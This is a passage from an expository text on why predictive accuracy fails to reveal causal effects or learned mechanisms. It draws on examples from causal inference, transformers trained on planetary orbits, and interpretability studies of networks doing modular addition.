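They illustrate the gap with an invented drug. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. The drug raises the survival rate of resistant patients from 70% to 100%, but lowers everyone else's from 30% to zero. Most resistant patients have high blood pressure and nobody else does, and doctors usually give the drug to patients with high blood pressure and withhold it from the rest. As a result, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated ones. The drug looks life-saving, but only 25% of patients would survive if everyone took it, compared with 40% if nobody did. This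 is the reverse of the earlier example of high-risk patients, in which a life-saving treatment looked deadly.

Bareinboim and colleagues stress that the theorem does not rule out learning causal effects from observation. If we know that blood pressure is the only thing about a patient that influences the doctors' choice, we can compare treated and untreated patients with the same blood pressure and weight the results by how common each group is, which gives the correct 25% and 40%. But that knowledge has to come from outside the data, because the same records could have come from doctors who also acted on something they never wrote down, and the calculation would then be wrong.

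### How a better prediction can spoil the effect

Neither fit nor held-out accuracy can confirm an effect, and the more accurate model is not necessarily the safer choice. Adding a variable that the treatment affects often makes a model's predictions more accurate but its effect estimate worse.

Suppose a coin toss decides who receives training, so that simply comparing the trained and untrained groups is sound. Training leads people to work two more months a year on average, and each month of work adds $1,000 to their earnings, so the true effect is $2,000 a year. For reasons unrelated to training, months worked vary with a standard deviation of one month, and earnings for a given number of months vary with a standard deviation of $1,000.

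| Predictors | Coefficient on training | Expected squared error (in millions of squared dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | $2,000 | 2 |
| Training and months worked | $0 | 1 |

The second model halves the squared error on new people, so a developer choosing by held-out score would pick it. Anyone who then read its training coefficient as the programme's effect on pay would conclude that the programme is useless. The coefficient is zero because the model holds time worked constant, and the training raises pay by increasing the time people work.

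Controlling for a variable that both the treatment and the outcome affect can do more damage. *Goodness of fit is not the objective in causal-first projects* (Vincent, 2026) simulated 4,000 customers of an online shop. Seeing an advert raised a customer's purchases by 1.79 units on average, 0.8 directly and 0.99 by making the customer more active on the site. The better-fitting of two models included that activity and a later score that rose with both adverts and purchases, and it found little or no effect. Among customers with the same later score, those who saw the advert tended to have bought less, because the advert had already raised their score. The other model, which used only the advert and earlier site visits, fitted less well but came much closer to the true effect. Vincent measured fit on the data used to build the models, but with so many customers and only four predictors, the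 ranking would probably be the same on held-out data.

The model that fits best can also get the sign of an effect wrong. *When Everyone Can Build a Model* (van Aalst, Ribeiro and Matuszyńska, 2026) simulates a drug that lowers blood pressure, but the set of variables that fitted the data best implied that the drug raised it.

*To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) is the classic account of why the best model for explaining an outcome may not be the best for predicting it. The expected squared error of a prediction is the sum of unavoidable noise, the square of the model's bias, and the variance that comes from fitting it to a limited sample. Someone who wants to explain an outcome tries to keep the bias small, while someone who wants to predict it cares only about the total. With few or noisy data, a model that leaves out a real cause can therefore predict better than the true model.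 The job-training example is different because the larger model describes earnings correctly and would still predict better with unlimited data. However, its coefficient for training measures something other than the effect in question.

### Scores for effect estimates

Statisticians have tried to build held-out scores that judge the estimated effect itself. One of the best known is the R-loss, which Xinkun Nie and Stefan Wager proposed. Let τ(X) be a model's estimate of the effect on people with characteristics X. Let m(X) be the average outcome of such people, whether treated or not, and e(X) their probability of treatment. The score on n held-out people is

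R-loss(τ) = (1/n) Σᵢ [(Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ)) − (Wᵢ − e(Xᵢ)) τ(Xᵢ)]²

The first bracket is how far a person's outcome lies above or below the average for similar people. The second is how far their treatment departs from what was likely for them. If treatment helps, people who received it should do better than similar people on average, by an amount that depends on the effect. Under unconfoundedness, and with m and e correct, the expected R-loss is a constant plus the average of

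e(X)(1 − e(X)) (τ(X) − true effect)²

so the true effect has the lowest expected score. Where nearly everyone or nearly no one receives the treatment, e(1 − e) is close to zero and errors hardly count.

The R-loss thus replaces the missing outcome with the assumption that similar people differ in treatment only by chance. In the earlier hospital example, the treatment lowers the death rate by 10 points for high-risk patients and 5 points for the others. If the records include each patient's risk, the R-loss favours these figures. If they do not, the assumption fails, and the R-loss favours a model in which the treatment raises the death rate by 14.5 points, the raw difference between 27.5% and 13%. Adding more held-out patients would make the R-loss more certain to choose this wrong model.

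Doubly robust scores rest on the same assumption but are less sensitive to errors in the supporting models. They use predictions of the outcome with treatment, μ₁(X), and without it, μ₀(X), and correct them with the observed outcome:

ψ = μ₁(X) − μ₀(X) + W(Y − μ₁(X)) / e(X) − (1 − W)(Y − μ₀(X)) / (1 − e(X))

The score is the average squared difference between ψ and τ(X). Suppose a man had a 25% chance of training, and the models predict that he would earn $5,000 with it and $4,500 without it. He trained and earned $5,400, so ψ is $500 + $400/0.25, or $2,100. ψ is very noisy for one man, but over many similar people it averages out to the true effect if either the outcome predictions or the treatment probabilities are correct.

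This protection fails when there is a hidden confounder, because both kinds of model are then wrong about the missing outcomes. Poor overlap is also a problem, because ψ divides by the probability of the treatment a person received. In Dehejia and Wahba's PSID data, more than half of the 185 trainees had a propensity score above 0.8, but only seven comparison men did. A score calculated from these data would depend heavily on those seven men.

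Researchers can measure how well such scores choose models only when they know the true effects, usually in simulated data. Schuler, Baiocchi and colleagues (2018), in *A comparison of methods for model selection when estimating individual treatment effects*, found that the R-loss was the most reliable of the scores they tried. Curth and van der Schaar (2023), in *In Search of Insights, Not Magic Bullets*, found no overall winner, partly because scores tend to favour models built in the same way as the scores. Mahajan, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Analysis of Model Selection for Heterogeneous Causal Effect Estimation*, recommend tuning the candidate models carefully and combining several good ones.

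These comparisons are useful to someone who already has good reason to assume unconfoundedness. They don't help much with LaLonde's problem, because simulations of this kind generally give the models every confounder. The scores are much more reliable on held-out participants from a randomised experiment, where the organisers know e(X) and random assignment prevents confounding.

### Leaving out a variable instead of a person

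Another approach tests the causal graph. Causal discovery algorithms infer from data which variables affect which, but researchers seldom know the true graph for real data, so they cannot easily tell whether an algorithm has worked. In *Cross-validating causal discovery via Leave-One-Variable-Out*, Schkoda, Faller and colleagues (2025) propose a check that needs no true graph. They pick two variables and run the algorithm twice, once without each. They then use the resulting graphs to predict how the two variables are related, and compare the prediction with the data.

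In the earlier example, suppose we give the algorithm data on only rain and harvests, and it infers that rain affects the harvest. We then give it data on only harvests and lorries, and it infers that the harvest affects the number of lorries, with no hidden common cause. Rain cannot also affect lorries directly, because that would make it a common cause of both harvests and lorries. The correlation between rain and lorries should therefore be the product of the other two correlations. In region A these are 0.71 and 0.82, so the predicted correlation is 0.58, which matches the actual figure. A correlation of 0.9 would have shown that at least one of the inferred graphs was wrong. Without the graphs, the two known correlations would have allowed anything from 0.17 to 0.99.

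Schkoda and colleagues compare each prediction with a baseline that ignores the arrows and assumes the two variables are related only through the others. With three variables, the baseline also gives 0.58, so the test is informative only in larger graphs. In simulations with ten variables, the prediction error of one algorithm, DirectLiNGAM, tended to rise with the number of mistakes in its graphs (rank correlation 0.66). For another algorithm, tested on five variables, the correlation was only 0.23. The method could not make a prediction in 23% of the DirectLiNGAM runs and 3% of the others.

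This test has no outcomes to check against, so it assumes that an algorithm that gets the graph wrong will give contradictory results when run on different variables. Many do, but some make consistent mistakes. An algorithm that reversed both arrows, so that lorries affected the harvest and the harvest affected the rain, would also predict a correlation of 0.58 and pass. Sending extra lorries to the farms and checking whether the harvest grew would expose the mistake.

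## Planetary orbits: accurate forecasts without Newton's law

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Decades later, Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a force that weakens with the square of the distance. For one planet circling one star, the two theories forecast the same positions, so a held-out score on such orbits cannot distinguish them. But Newton's theory also covers tides, cannonballs and spacecraft.

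Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network only to forecast orbits and concluded, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, that it had not learned anything like Newton's theory. Three later papers repeated or varied the experiment and disagree about the reason.

### A network that forecasts orbits

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions of all the bodies at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as tokens, the units in which a language model reads text. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position from all the earlier ones.

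On held-out solar systems, the network's forecasts had an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect. A high R² is easy to reach here because a planet moves so little between two records that predicting no movement already removes 99.8% of the squared error of guessing the orbit's average position. But the network was far more accurate than this no-movement rule. Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

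### The inductive bias probe

The researchers could not tell from the forecasts what the network had learned about physics, so they tested its inductive bias, which is how it generalizes from a few examples of a new task. In Newton's theory, the state of a solar system consists of its bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and nothing else matters. Someone who knows the theory would therefore treat two solar systems alike at moments when their states are the same. The inductive bias probe checks whether a network also generalizes according to the state.

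The researchers also studied a much simpler world, a line with a few positions, where the method is easiest to follow. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) compares this world to a row of lily pads, where a frog calls out "right", "left" or "stay" at each turn. The state is the pad the frog is on, and a network learns to predict the next call from the earlier ones.

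To apply the probe, the researcher tosses a coin for each pad to label it 0 or 1. They then fine-tune the network, which means continuing its training on new data, with a small set of call sequences, each labelled according to the pad where the frog ends up. Finally, they ask the network to label other sequences. They repeat this many times with fresh coin tosses, always starting from the original network, and calculate two measures:

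R-IB = P(same answer | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

R-IB measures whether the network makes similar predictions for inputs in the same state, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes between states. On both rescaled metrics, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

Suppose the frog starts on the first pad. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both take it to the second pad, while "right, right, stay" and "right, stay, right" both take it to the third. The table compares three imaginary networks on these four sequences. We assume that the network that relies on the last call assigns a random answer to each possible last call in each round.

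| The network goes by | Same answer, same pad | Same answer, different pads | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pad | 100% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| The last call | 50% | 62.5% | 0 | 0.75 |
| Nothing (always gives the same answer) | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0 |

Even the perfect network gives two different pads the same answer half the time, because their coin tosses agree half the time. The last row shows why one measure is not enough, since a network that gives every input the same answer gets a perfect score for respecting the state.

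With few pads, the real networks did well. With five pads, a transformer scored only 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB, although its most probable next call was always legal. An LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, scored 0.78 on R-IB and 0.92 on D-IB.

States in the solar systems vary continuously, so the researchers measured how similar the network's answers were instead of counting identical ones:

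similarity(x, x′) = −average over datasets D of (m_D(x) − m_D(x′))²

Here m_D(x) is the network's prediction for orbit x after fine-tuning on dataset D. They made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, labeled with linear functions of the state, and compared the network's similarities with those of an oracle, a simple model given the true state. The two sets of similarities would have matched if the network had generalized from the examples as the oracle did, but its predictions were often similar for very different states and different for nearly identical ones.

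### Othello: enough of the board to list the legal moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a grid. The researchers trained networks to predict the next move from the list of earlier moves, without showing them the board. The transformer's top choice was legal 99.9% of the time. With the board as the state, the transformer scored 0.70 on the probe's R-IB and 0.62 on its D-IB.

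Different boards can allow the same next moves, and the networks tended to confuse such boards. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. All five types of network showed this gap. When one type, Mamba, was fine-tuned to output the whole board, its boards often contained errors but still allowed exactly the right moves. That is enough for the original task, because the network receives the full list of moves again at every turn and never has to keep track of the complete board from one turn to the next.

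The Othello results also include a control, a transformer with no earlier training that went through the same fine-tuning. It scored 0.71 on R-IB and 0.84 on D-IB, so by these measures learning the game had made the network no better, and in one respect worse. But when both networks were trained to identify which player had more discs, the one that had learned the game was right 95.6% of the time and the control only 75.4%. Learning the game had taught the network something useful about the board that the probe did not detect. A low score on the probe is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned nothing about the state.

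### Asking the network for the force

Vafa and colleagues then tested for Newton's law directly. The law gives the force between a planet of mass m₁ and a star of mass m₂ at distance r as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. They fine-tuned the network on the orbits of our own solar system, supplying the true force, as an arrow with a direction and a length, at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor.

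In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned it to predict only the strength of the force in thousands of simulated one-planet systems. For each of five samples, which they call galaxies, they summarised its predictions by symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers.

| Sample | Formula that best fitted the network's predictions |
|---|---|
| Galaxy 1 | F ∝ (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
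| Galaxy 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of these formulas do not contain the distance. The researchers conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. Their appendix makes this conclusion doubtful, because each galaxy is a random sample of 1,000 points from the same test orbits, and one fine-tuned network made all the predictions. If no short formula fits all those predictions, the search will return whichever expression happens to suit each sample, and different samples will produce different expressions. The table does show that the predictions did not follow Newton's law, because the same search found that law in all five samples when the predictions came from an oracle.

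### Could the network have known a planet's mass?

Asking for the strength of the force raises a further problem. The force is proportional to the planet's mass, m₁, but that mass does not affect the planet's path. Dividing the force by m₁ gives the planet's acceleration, G m₂/r², which does not depend on m₁. In real solar systems, astronomers can infer a planet's mass from its pull on other planets and on its star. The simulation left out the pull between planets, and the star's movement was negligible.

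The planets' masses ranged from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ of the sun's, or from slightly less than Mercury's to slightly more than Jupiter's. Two planets could therefore follow the same path while the forces on them differed by a factor of 10,000. No network could distinguish the two planets by their positions, even if it had learned Newton's law perfectly.

The researchers partly allowed for this by including two labelled forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. If the force is 8 units at distance 1, Newton's law implies that it is 2 units at distance 2, whatever the masses. But to use this relationship, the network would have had to store a separate constant in its weights for each of 1,000 test orbits. The oracle received the masses directly and only had to copy from the most similar labelled states. The comparison was therefore unfair, and the network could have failed because it stored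 these constants poorly or because it had not learned the law.

The difficulty of inferring masses from an orbit does not explain all of the results. In the experiment with arrows, the researchers divided the forces in each orbit by the largest one, which leaves (smallest distance / distance)². Both masses cancel, yet the predictions were still poor. The researchers also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, in which both bodies move visibly. The ratio of the bodies' distances from their common centre of mass gives the ratio of their masses, and the size and period of the orbit give their total mass, so a network could in principle work out both masses. It still did badly on the probe, and the formula for its forces was F ∝ m₁/exp(r).

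The researchers gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro an easier version of the task. These language models received a planet's coordinates at 450 times and the force at ten of them, but were not told that the numbers were forces. Multiplying any of the ten forces by the square of the planet's distance from the sun at that time would have given the missing constant. The models' predictions were mostly poor, but they date from 2025 and newer models may well do better.

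These data can identify the inverse-square law, though not the planet's mass, because a planet on an elongated orbit passes through many distances from the same star. A narrower set of orbits might not be enough. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, compare gravity with a spring-like force proportional to distance. If both have strength 1 at distance 1, an object circling at that distance follows the same path under either law, so even an endless, perfect recording of it could not distinguish them. Releasing the object from rest at distance 2 would reveal the difference, because gravity would accelerate it inward at 1/4 and the spring-like force at 2.

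### Ellipses or forces, depending on the context

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure to choices in how Vafa and colleagues set up the network. The first is the use of the 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the sun. The network represents each bin by a list of 768 numbers. These lists start out random, so neighbouring bins are initially no more alike than distant ones, and the network has to learn from data which positions are close together.

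To see how well it had done so, Liu and colleagues used a linear probe, a simple formula that tries to read a quantity off a network's internal numbers:

estimate = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The h's are the network's internal numbers. The researcher fits the weights w and the constant b to examples where the quantity is known, without changing the network. The best such formula recovered the bins' coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. On a map made this way, a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds.

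In smaller experiments with waves instead of orbits, the error of the map followed a regular pattern:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33)

where D is the number of training tokens and V the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

Liu and colleagues call a poor map a "deal breaker" for learning physics, which seems too strong. The original network could hardly have forecast orbits so well without usable information about distance, and later layers may hold that information even if the first layer represents it badly.

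Liu and colleagues instead gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. With continuous coordinates, small errors build up when the network forecasts from its own forecasts, and the simulated planet soon falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues prevented this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to forecast from imperfect inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates worked better than bins at every training set size they tried.

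They then varied the context length, the number of past positions the network can use at once, and fitted linear probes for the force and for the shape of the ellipse.

| Context | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse | Long-range forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | Higher |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | Lower |

Two positions are enough because Newton's theory needs only a planet's position and velocity to calculate what happens next. With a time step of 0.2, as in their data, the next position is approximately

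next = 2 × current − previous + 0.04 × acceleration

Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 and is now at (1, 0), having come from (0.980, −0.199). Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). Accounting for the acceleration of 1 towards the star changes the forecast to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimals.

The long-context network forecast better because it could average over many positions. When a network sees only two positions, an error of 0.001 in one of them changes the implied velocity by 0.005, and the resulting error grows with every step. A developer choosing by forecast accuracy would therefore have picked the network that encoded ellipses over the one that encoded forces.

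Whether that would be a mistake depends on the purpose. Liu points out in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* that people can predict the flight of a ball without Newton's equations. Every orbit in these data is an ellipse, so someone who only wants to forecast similar orbits should take the more accurate network. But if a collision changed a planet's orbit, a network that calculates forces should forecast the new orbit correctly after two new observations, while one that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions would mix the old orbit with the new one.

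The force network also had an easier task than the original network. All of Liu and colleagues' orbits circle a star of the same mass, so the acceleration depends only on the planet's position. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the stars' masses range from 0.5 to 5 times the sun's, so the same two positions lead to different next positions around a light star and a heavy one. A network limited to two positions of a single planet could not forecast accurately on this data, because it would need at least a third position to work out how strongly the star pulls. The short context therefore led to a representation of force when every star had the same mass, but it is not a general method for learning Newton's law.

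### A readable force may not be a force in use

A linear probe can show that a network contains information, but the network may not use it. For example, an X-ray network can encode a patient's race without using it for the diagnosis. Vafa and colleagues cite this as a reason to prefer their own method. They add that a probe's result can depend on how the researcher describes the state. In earlier work on Othello, labelling each disc as black or white gave different results from labelling it as the current player's or the opponent's.

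For an accurate network with a context of two, a readable force is also less surprising than it sounds. Rearranging the formula above gives

acceleration ≈ (next − 2 × current + previous) / 0.04

The network receives the current and previous positions and outputs the next one. If any layer holds all three in a form that a linear probe can read, the probe can obtain the horizontal and vertical components of the force by adding and subtracting the positions, even if the network never calculated a force to make its forecast. This does not explain why a probe could also read the total strength of the force, which is not a linear function of the positions.

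A researcher could test whether the network uses the force by changing the internal numbers that encode it and checking whether the forecast changes as Newton's law predicts. Liu and colleagues did not do this. Their results show that a force is much easier to read from one network than from the other, which is good evidence that the two represent orbits differently. But calling one of them Newtonian also assumes that it uses the force to compute its forecasts.

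### Fine-tuning can erase knowledge or create it

Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network instead of using linear probes, but fine-tuning changes the network under study. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment in *The Observer Effect in World Models* to see how much this matters. They left the trained network unchanged and fitted a linear probe for the force to one of its deeper layers. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the probe's estimates correlated with the true force at 0.91. A linear probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network's calculations had made the force easier to recover with a linear probe.

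Fine-tuning the whole network to predict the force produced predictions whose correlation with the true force was 0.05. For Jupiter, the correlation was about −0.9. Fine-tuning changed the deeper layers most. A planet's speed and distance became harder to read from those layers, while its mass remained as easy to read as before.

This is strong evidence that the original network held more information about the force than the fine-tuning test suggested, but the gap between 0.91 and 0.05 probably exaggerates the damage that fine-tuning does. The fine-tuning data, copied from the original study, contained only stars of one mass, while the linear probe appears to have learned from more varied systems. Internò and colleagues say they followed the original procedure, but they list a fine-tuning learning rate five times the one Vafa and colleagues had found to work best, and a high rate can destroy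 more of what a network has learned. The linear probe also did poorly on some planets. Its correlation fell to about 0.4 for Venus, and its estimates for Uranus were off by about 70% on average.

Testing a network by fine-tuning it can also make it look better than it was. In the same paper, the researchers trained networks to forecast a simulated supernova, but the forecasts were poor. Linear probes recovered almost no information about the explosion's internal energy, with a correlation of at most about 0.2 and an average error of 140%. After fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.71 and the error 18%, because the network had learned about energy during the test.

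A fine-tuned network's score is therefore a poor measure of what it had learned before fine-tuning. It is a better measure of how the network learns a new task from a few examples, which is what Vafa and colleagues set out to study. A network can encode the force in a readable form and still fail to use it when fine-tuned, and that failure matters to a developer who plans to fine-tune it. Comparing the network with an untrained one after the same fine-tuning, as in the Othello experiment, would show how much the earlier training contributed.

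### Adding physics to the training

The most recent of these papers, *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026), kept the 7,000 bins but, in one version, also trained the network to estimate each planet's angular momentum. This quantity combines mass, distance and sideways speed, and it stays constant along an orbit. The forecasts did not use these estimates, but their average squared error over five training runs still fell from 0.86 to 0.14 (in squared Earth–sun distances). Since the bins had not changed, the improvement shows that they were not the only obstacle.

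Another version predicted each planet's movement relative to its star, with an extra training goal that linked changes in the network's internal numbers to that movement. After fine-tuning with 25 labelled forces per orbit, it predicted the direction of the force more accurately. The average cosine of the angle between the predicted and true force rose from 0.337 to 0.544, where 1 is perfect agreement. A cosine of 0.544 corresponds to an angle of about 57 degrees, so the directions were still far from right. The result comes from a single training run.

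This test avoids the problem of the unknown mass, because the force points towards the star whatever the planet's mass. But it measures only the force's direction, so it provides little evidence about whether a network has learned Newton's law. A network that always pointed at the star would score 1 even if it had learned nothing about how the force weakens with distance. Christou and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested how the strength of the force depends on mass.

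The version with the best force directions had a squared forecast error that averaged 0.14 over three training runs, while a version given the bodies' distances and relative movements explicitly averaged 0.06. Choosing the network with the lowest forecast error would again have meant rejecting the one that did best on forces.

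## Modular addition: telling two algorithms apart by looking inside the network

Nobody has worked out exactly how the orbit networks make their forecasts. Researchers have done this for some small networks with an easier task, addition modulo 113. To add two numbers modulo 113, one adds them as usual and takes the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The numbers run from 0 to 112, so there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, and a researcher can test a network on all of them.

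### From a lookup table to a rule

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on arithmetic tables of this kind. They presented each number as a separate symbol, so a network had to learn from the examples how the numbers are related. In their best-known run, on division modulo 97, the network got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps. Its held-out accuracy barely improved until about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to become close to perfect. They called this delayed success grokking. It did not happen on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, where the networks only memorised, even with 95% of the table to learn from.

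Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and found ways to eliminate it on arithmetic tasks.

Held-out accuracy works well here for detecting memorization. Suppose a network has stored the answers to 30% of the 12,769 pairs as a lookup table. It can only guess at the other 70%, so it will get about one in 113 of them right. If it also uses the fact that a + b equals b + a, it will get about 30% of them right, because the table contains the mirror image of that many held-out pairs. A network that gets every held-out pair right must have learned something that carries over from the training pairs. As in the random-label experiment, the held-out score distinguishes the two networks when the training score cannot. If the test includes every remaining pair, a perfect score has no margin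 of error, and there is no new environment in which the rule could fail.

### Adding numbers with waves

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs and worked out how it finds the answers. The network places each number on a circle, representing a by cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is the frequency. The network then combines the two inputs with standard trigonometric identities:

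cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. The network needs no separate step to compute the remainder, because 113 steps around the circle lead back to the start.

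A clock face works the same way modulo 12. With a frequency of 1, each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their cosines are 0.5 and 0, and their sines are −0.87 and 1. For the sum, the identities give a cosine of 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and a sine of −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These values correspond to 30°, or 1 o'clock, which is 10 + 3 modulo 12.

But the answer 2 also scores 0.87, so a little noise could give it the highest score. A second frequency makes this less likely, so the table adds a wave with a frequency of 5, for which each hour is 150 degrees.

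| Possible answer to 10 + 3 | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 6 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Answers 12 down to 8 have the same scores as answers 2 up to 6. The waves align fully only at the correct answer, and the highest-scoring wrong answer now has half the correct answer's score instead of 87% of it.

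With any single frequency, the correct answer modulo 113 scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.998. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores about 2.6.

### Testing the explanation by removing parts

Nanda and colleagues first noticed regular patterns in the network. Its representation of the inputs had substantial components at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of these. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in activity.

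A network can contain such patterns without using them, as with the force that linear probes read from the orbit networks. To check that this network used the waves, the researchers performed ablations, meaning they removed or replaced parts of the network and measured how its loss changed. The loss is lower when the network gives more probability to the correct answers.

| Change to the network | Loss |
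|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace its output scores with a weighted sum of the five waves | 0.00000005 |
| Remove everything from its output scores except the five frequencies | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the signals for the five frequencies before the output | 5.27 |

Assigning equal probability to all 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73, so without the five frequencies the network did worse than guessing. Removing any one of the five also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not. The second and third rows are the most convincing. Discarding everything outside the explanation made the network slightly better, but it would have made the network worse if the explanation had left out something the network needed.

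### A rule that formed before the score rose

Nanda and colleagues then applied the same ablations to copies of the network saved during training. They calculated a restricted loss by keeping only the five frequencies, and an excluded loss by removing those frequencies and testing the network on its training pairs.

During the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised its examples and did not use the five frequencies. Over the next 8,000 passes, the ordinary training and held-out losses hardly changed, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The rise in excluded loss means that the network increasingly used the waves for answers it had previously recalled. The held-out loss dropped suddenly only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, while the network was losing its memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute the removal of those answers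 to weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's weights during training, because the waves need smaller weights than the memorised table.

Someone who stopped training after 9,000 passes would have seen a poor held-out score and concluded that the network had only memorised. Its answers did reflect memorisation, but an algorithm for modular addition was already forming inside it.

The researchers could not have used these measures to forecast when the held-out score would rise, because they learned which five frequencies to track from the finished network. They say they had no general way to make that prediction. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains part of the process. Frequencies compete within each neuron, and which one dominates depends on their strength and alignment at the start of training.

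### Two networks with the same answers

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. They used the name "Clock" for the method that Nanda and colleagues had found. Some of their networks could not learn how much attention to give each input, and these tended to use another method, the "Pizza".

A Pizza network also places the two numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. On a clock face, 10 and 3, 11 and 2, and 7 and 6 all add up to 1, and their midpoints all lie on one straight line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint. This is difficult when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of both 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 is the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10.

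The formulas for the scores show the difference:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor does not depend on c, so the same answer scores highest, but its margin shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. Pizza networks compensate by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle can be closer on another. One of Zhong and colleagues' Pizza networks got 32.8% of pairs right when left with a single circle and 91.4% when left with three. A Clock network with three circles got every pair right.

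Both intact networks answer all 3,481 possible pairs correctly, so no test of their answers can tell them apart. In the emerald and epidemic examples, by contrast, waiting would eventually distinguish the alternatives.

Zhong and colleagues told the two networks apart by examining their output scores as well as their answers. The Pizza network's score for the correct answer depended strongly on the difference between the two inputs, unlike the Clock network's. Output scores are not always enough, however. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two small networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs after a fixed delay have exactly the same probabilities for every input, so no number of trials that record only those outputs can distinguish them. Recording a single internal unit distinguished them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

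Later researchers disputed that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, studied hundreds of trained networks, including ones that Zhong and colleagues had published. They found that the supposed Clock networks also add the two points together, and argue that the Clock as originally described does not arise in practice. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe all these networks as versions of one procedure, in which each frequency narrows the answer to a set of possibilities and the correct answer is where the sets overlap. They compare the networks to search programs that store their lists differently but use the same algorithm.

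The dispute is partly about facts, such as what a network has calculated by the time its neurons receive their input, and partly about how much detail counts as part of an algorithm. It does not affect the argument about testing, since equally accurate networks can certainly differ inside. The two algorithms are also not the only possibilities. Only about a third of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer networks with perfect validation scores arranged the numbers in circles, and the researchers did not explain in detail how the others worked.

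### Whether the difference matters

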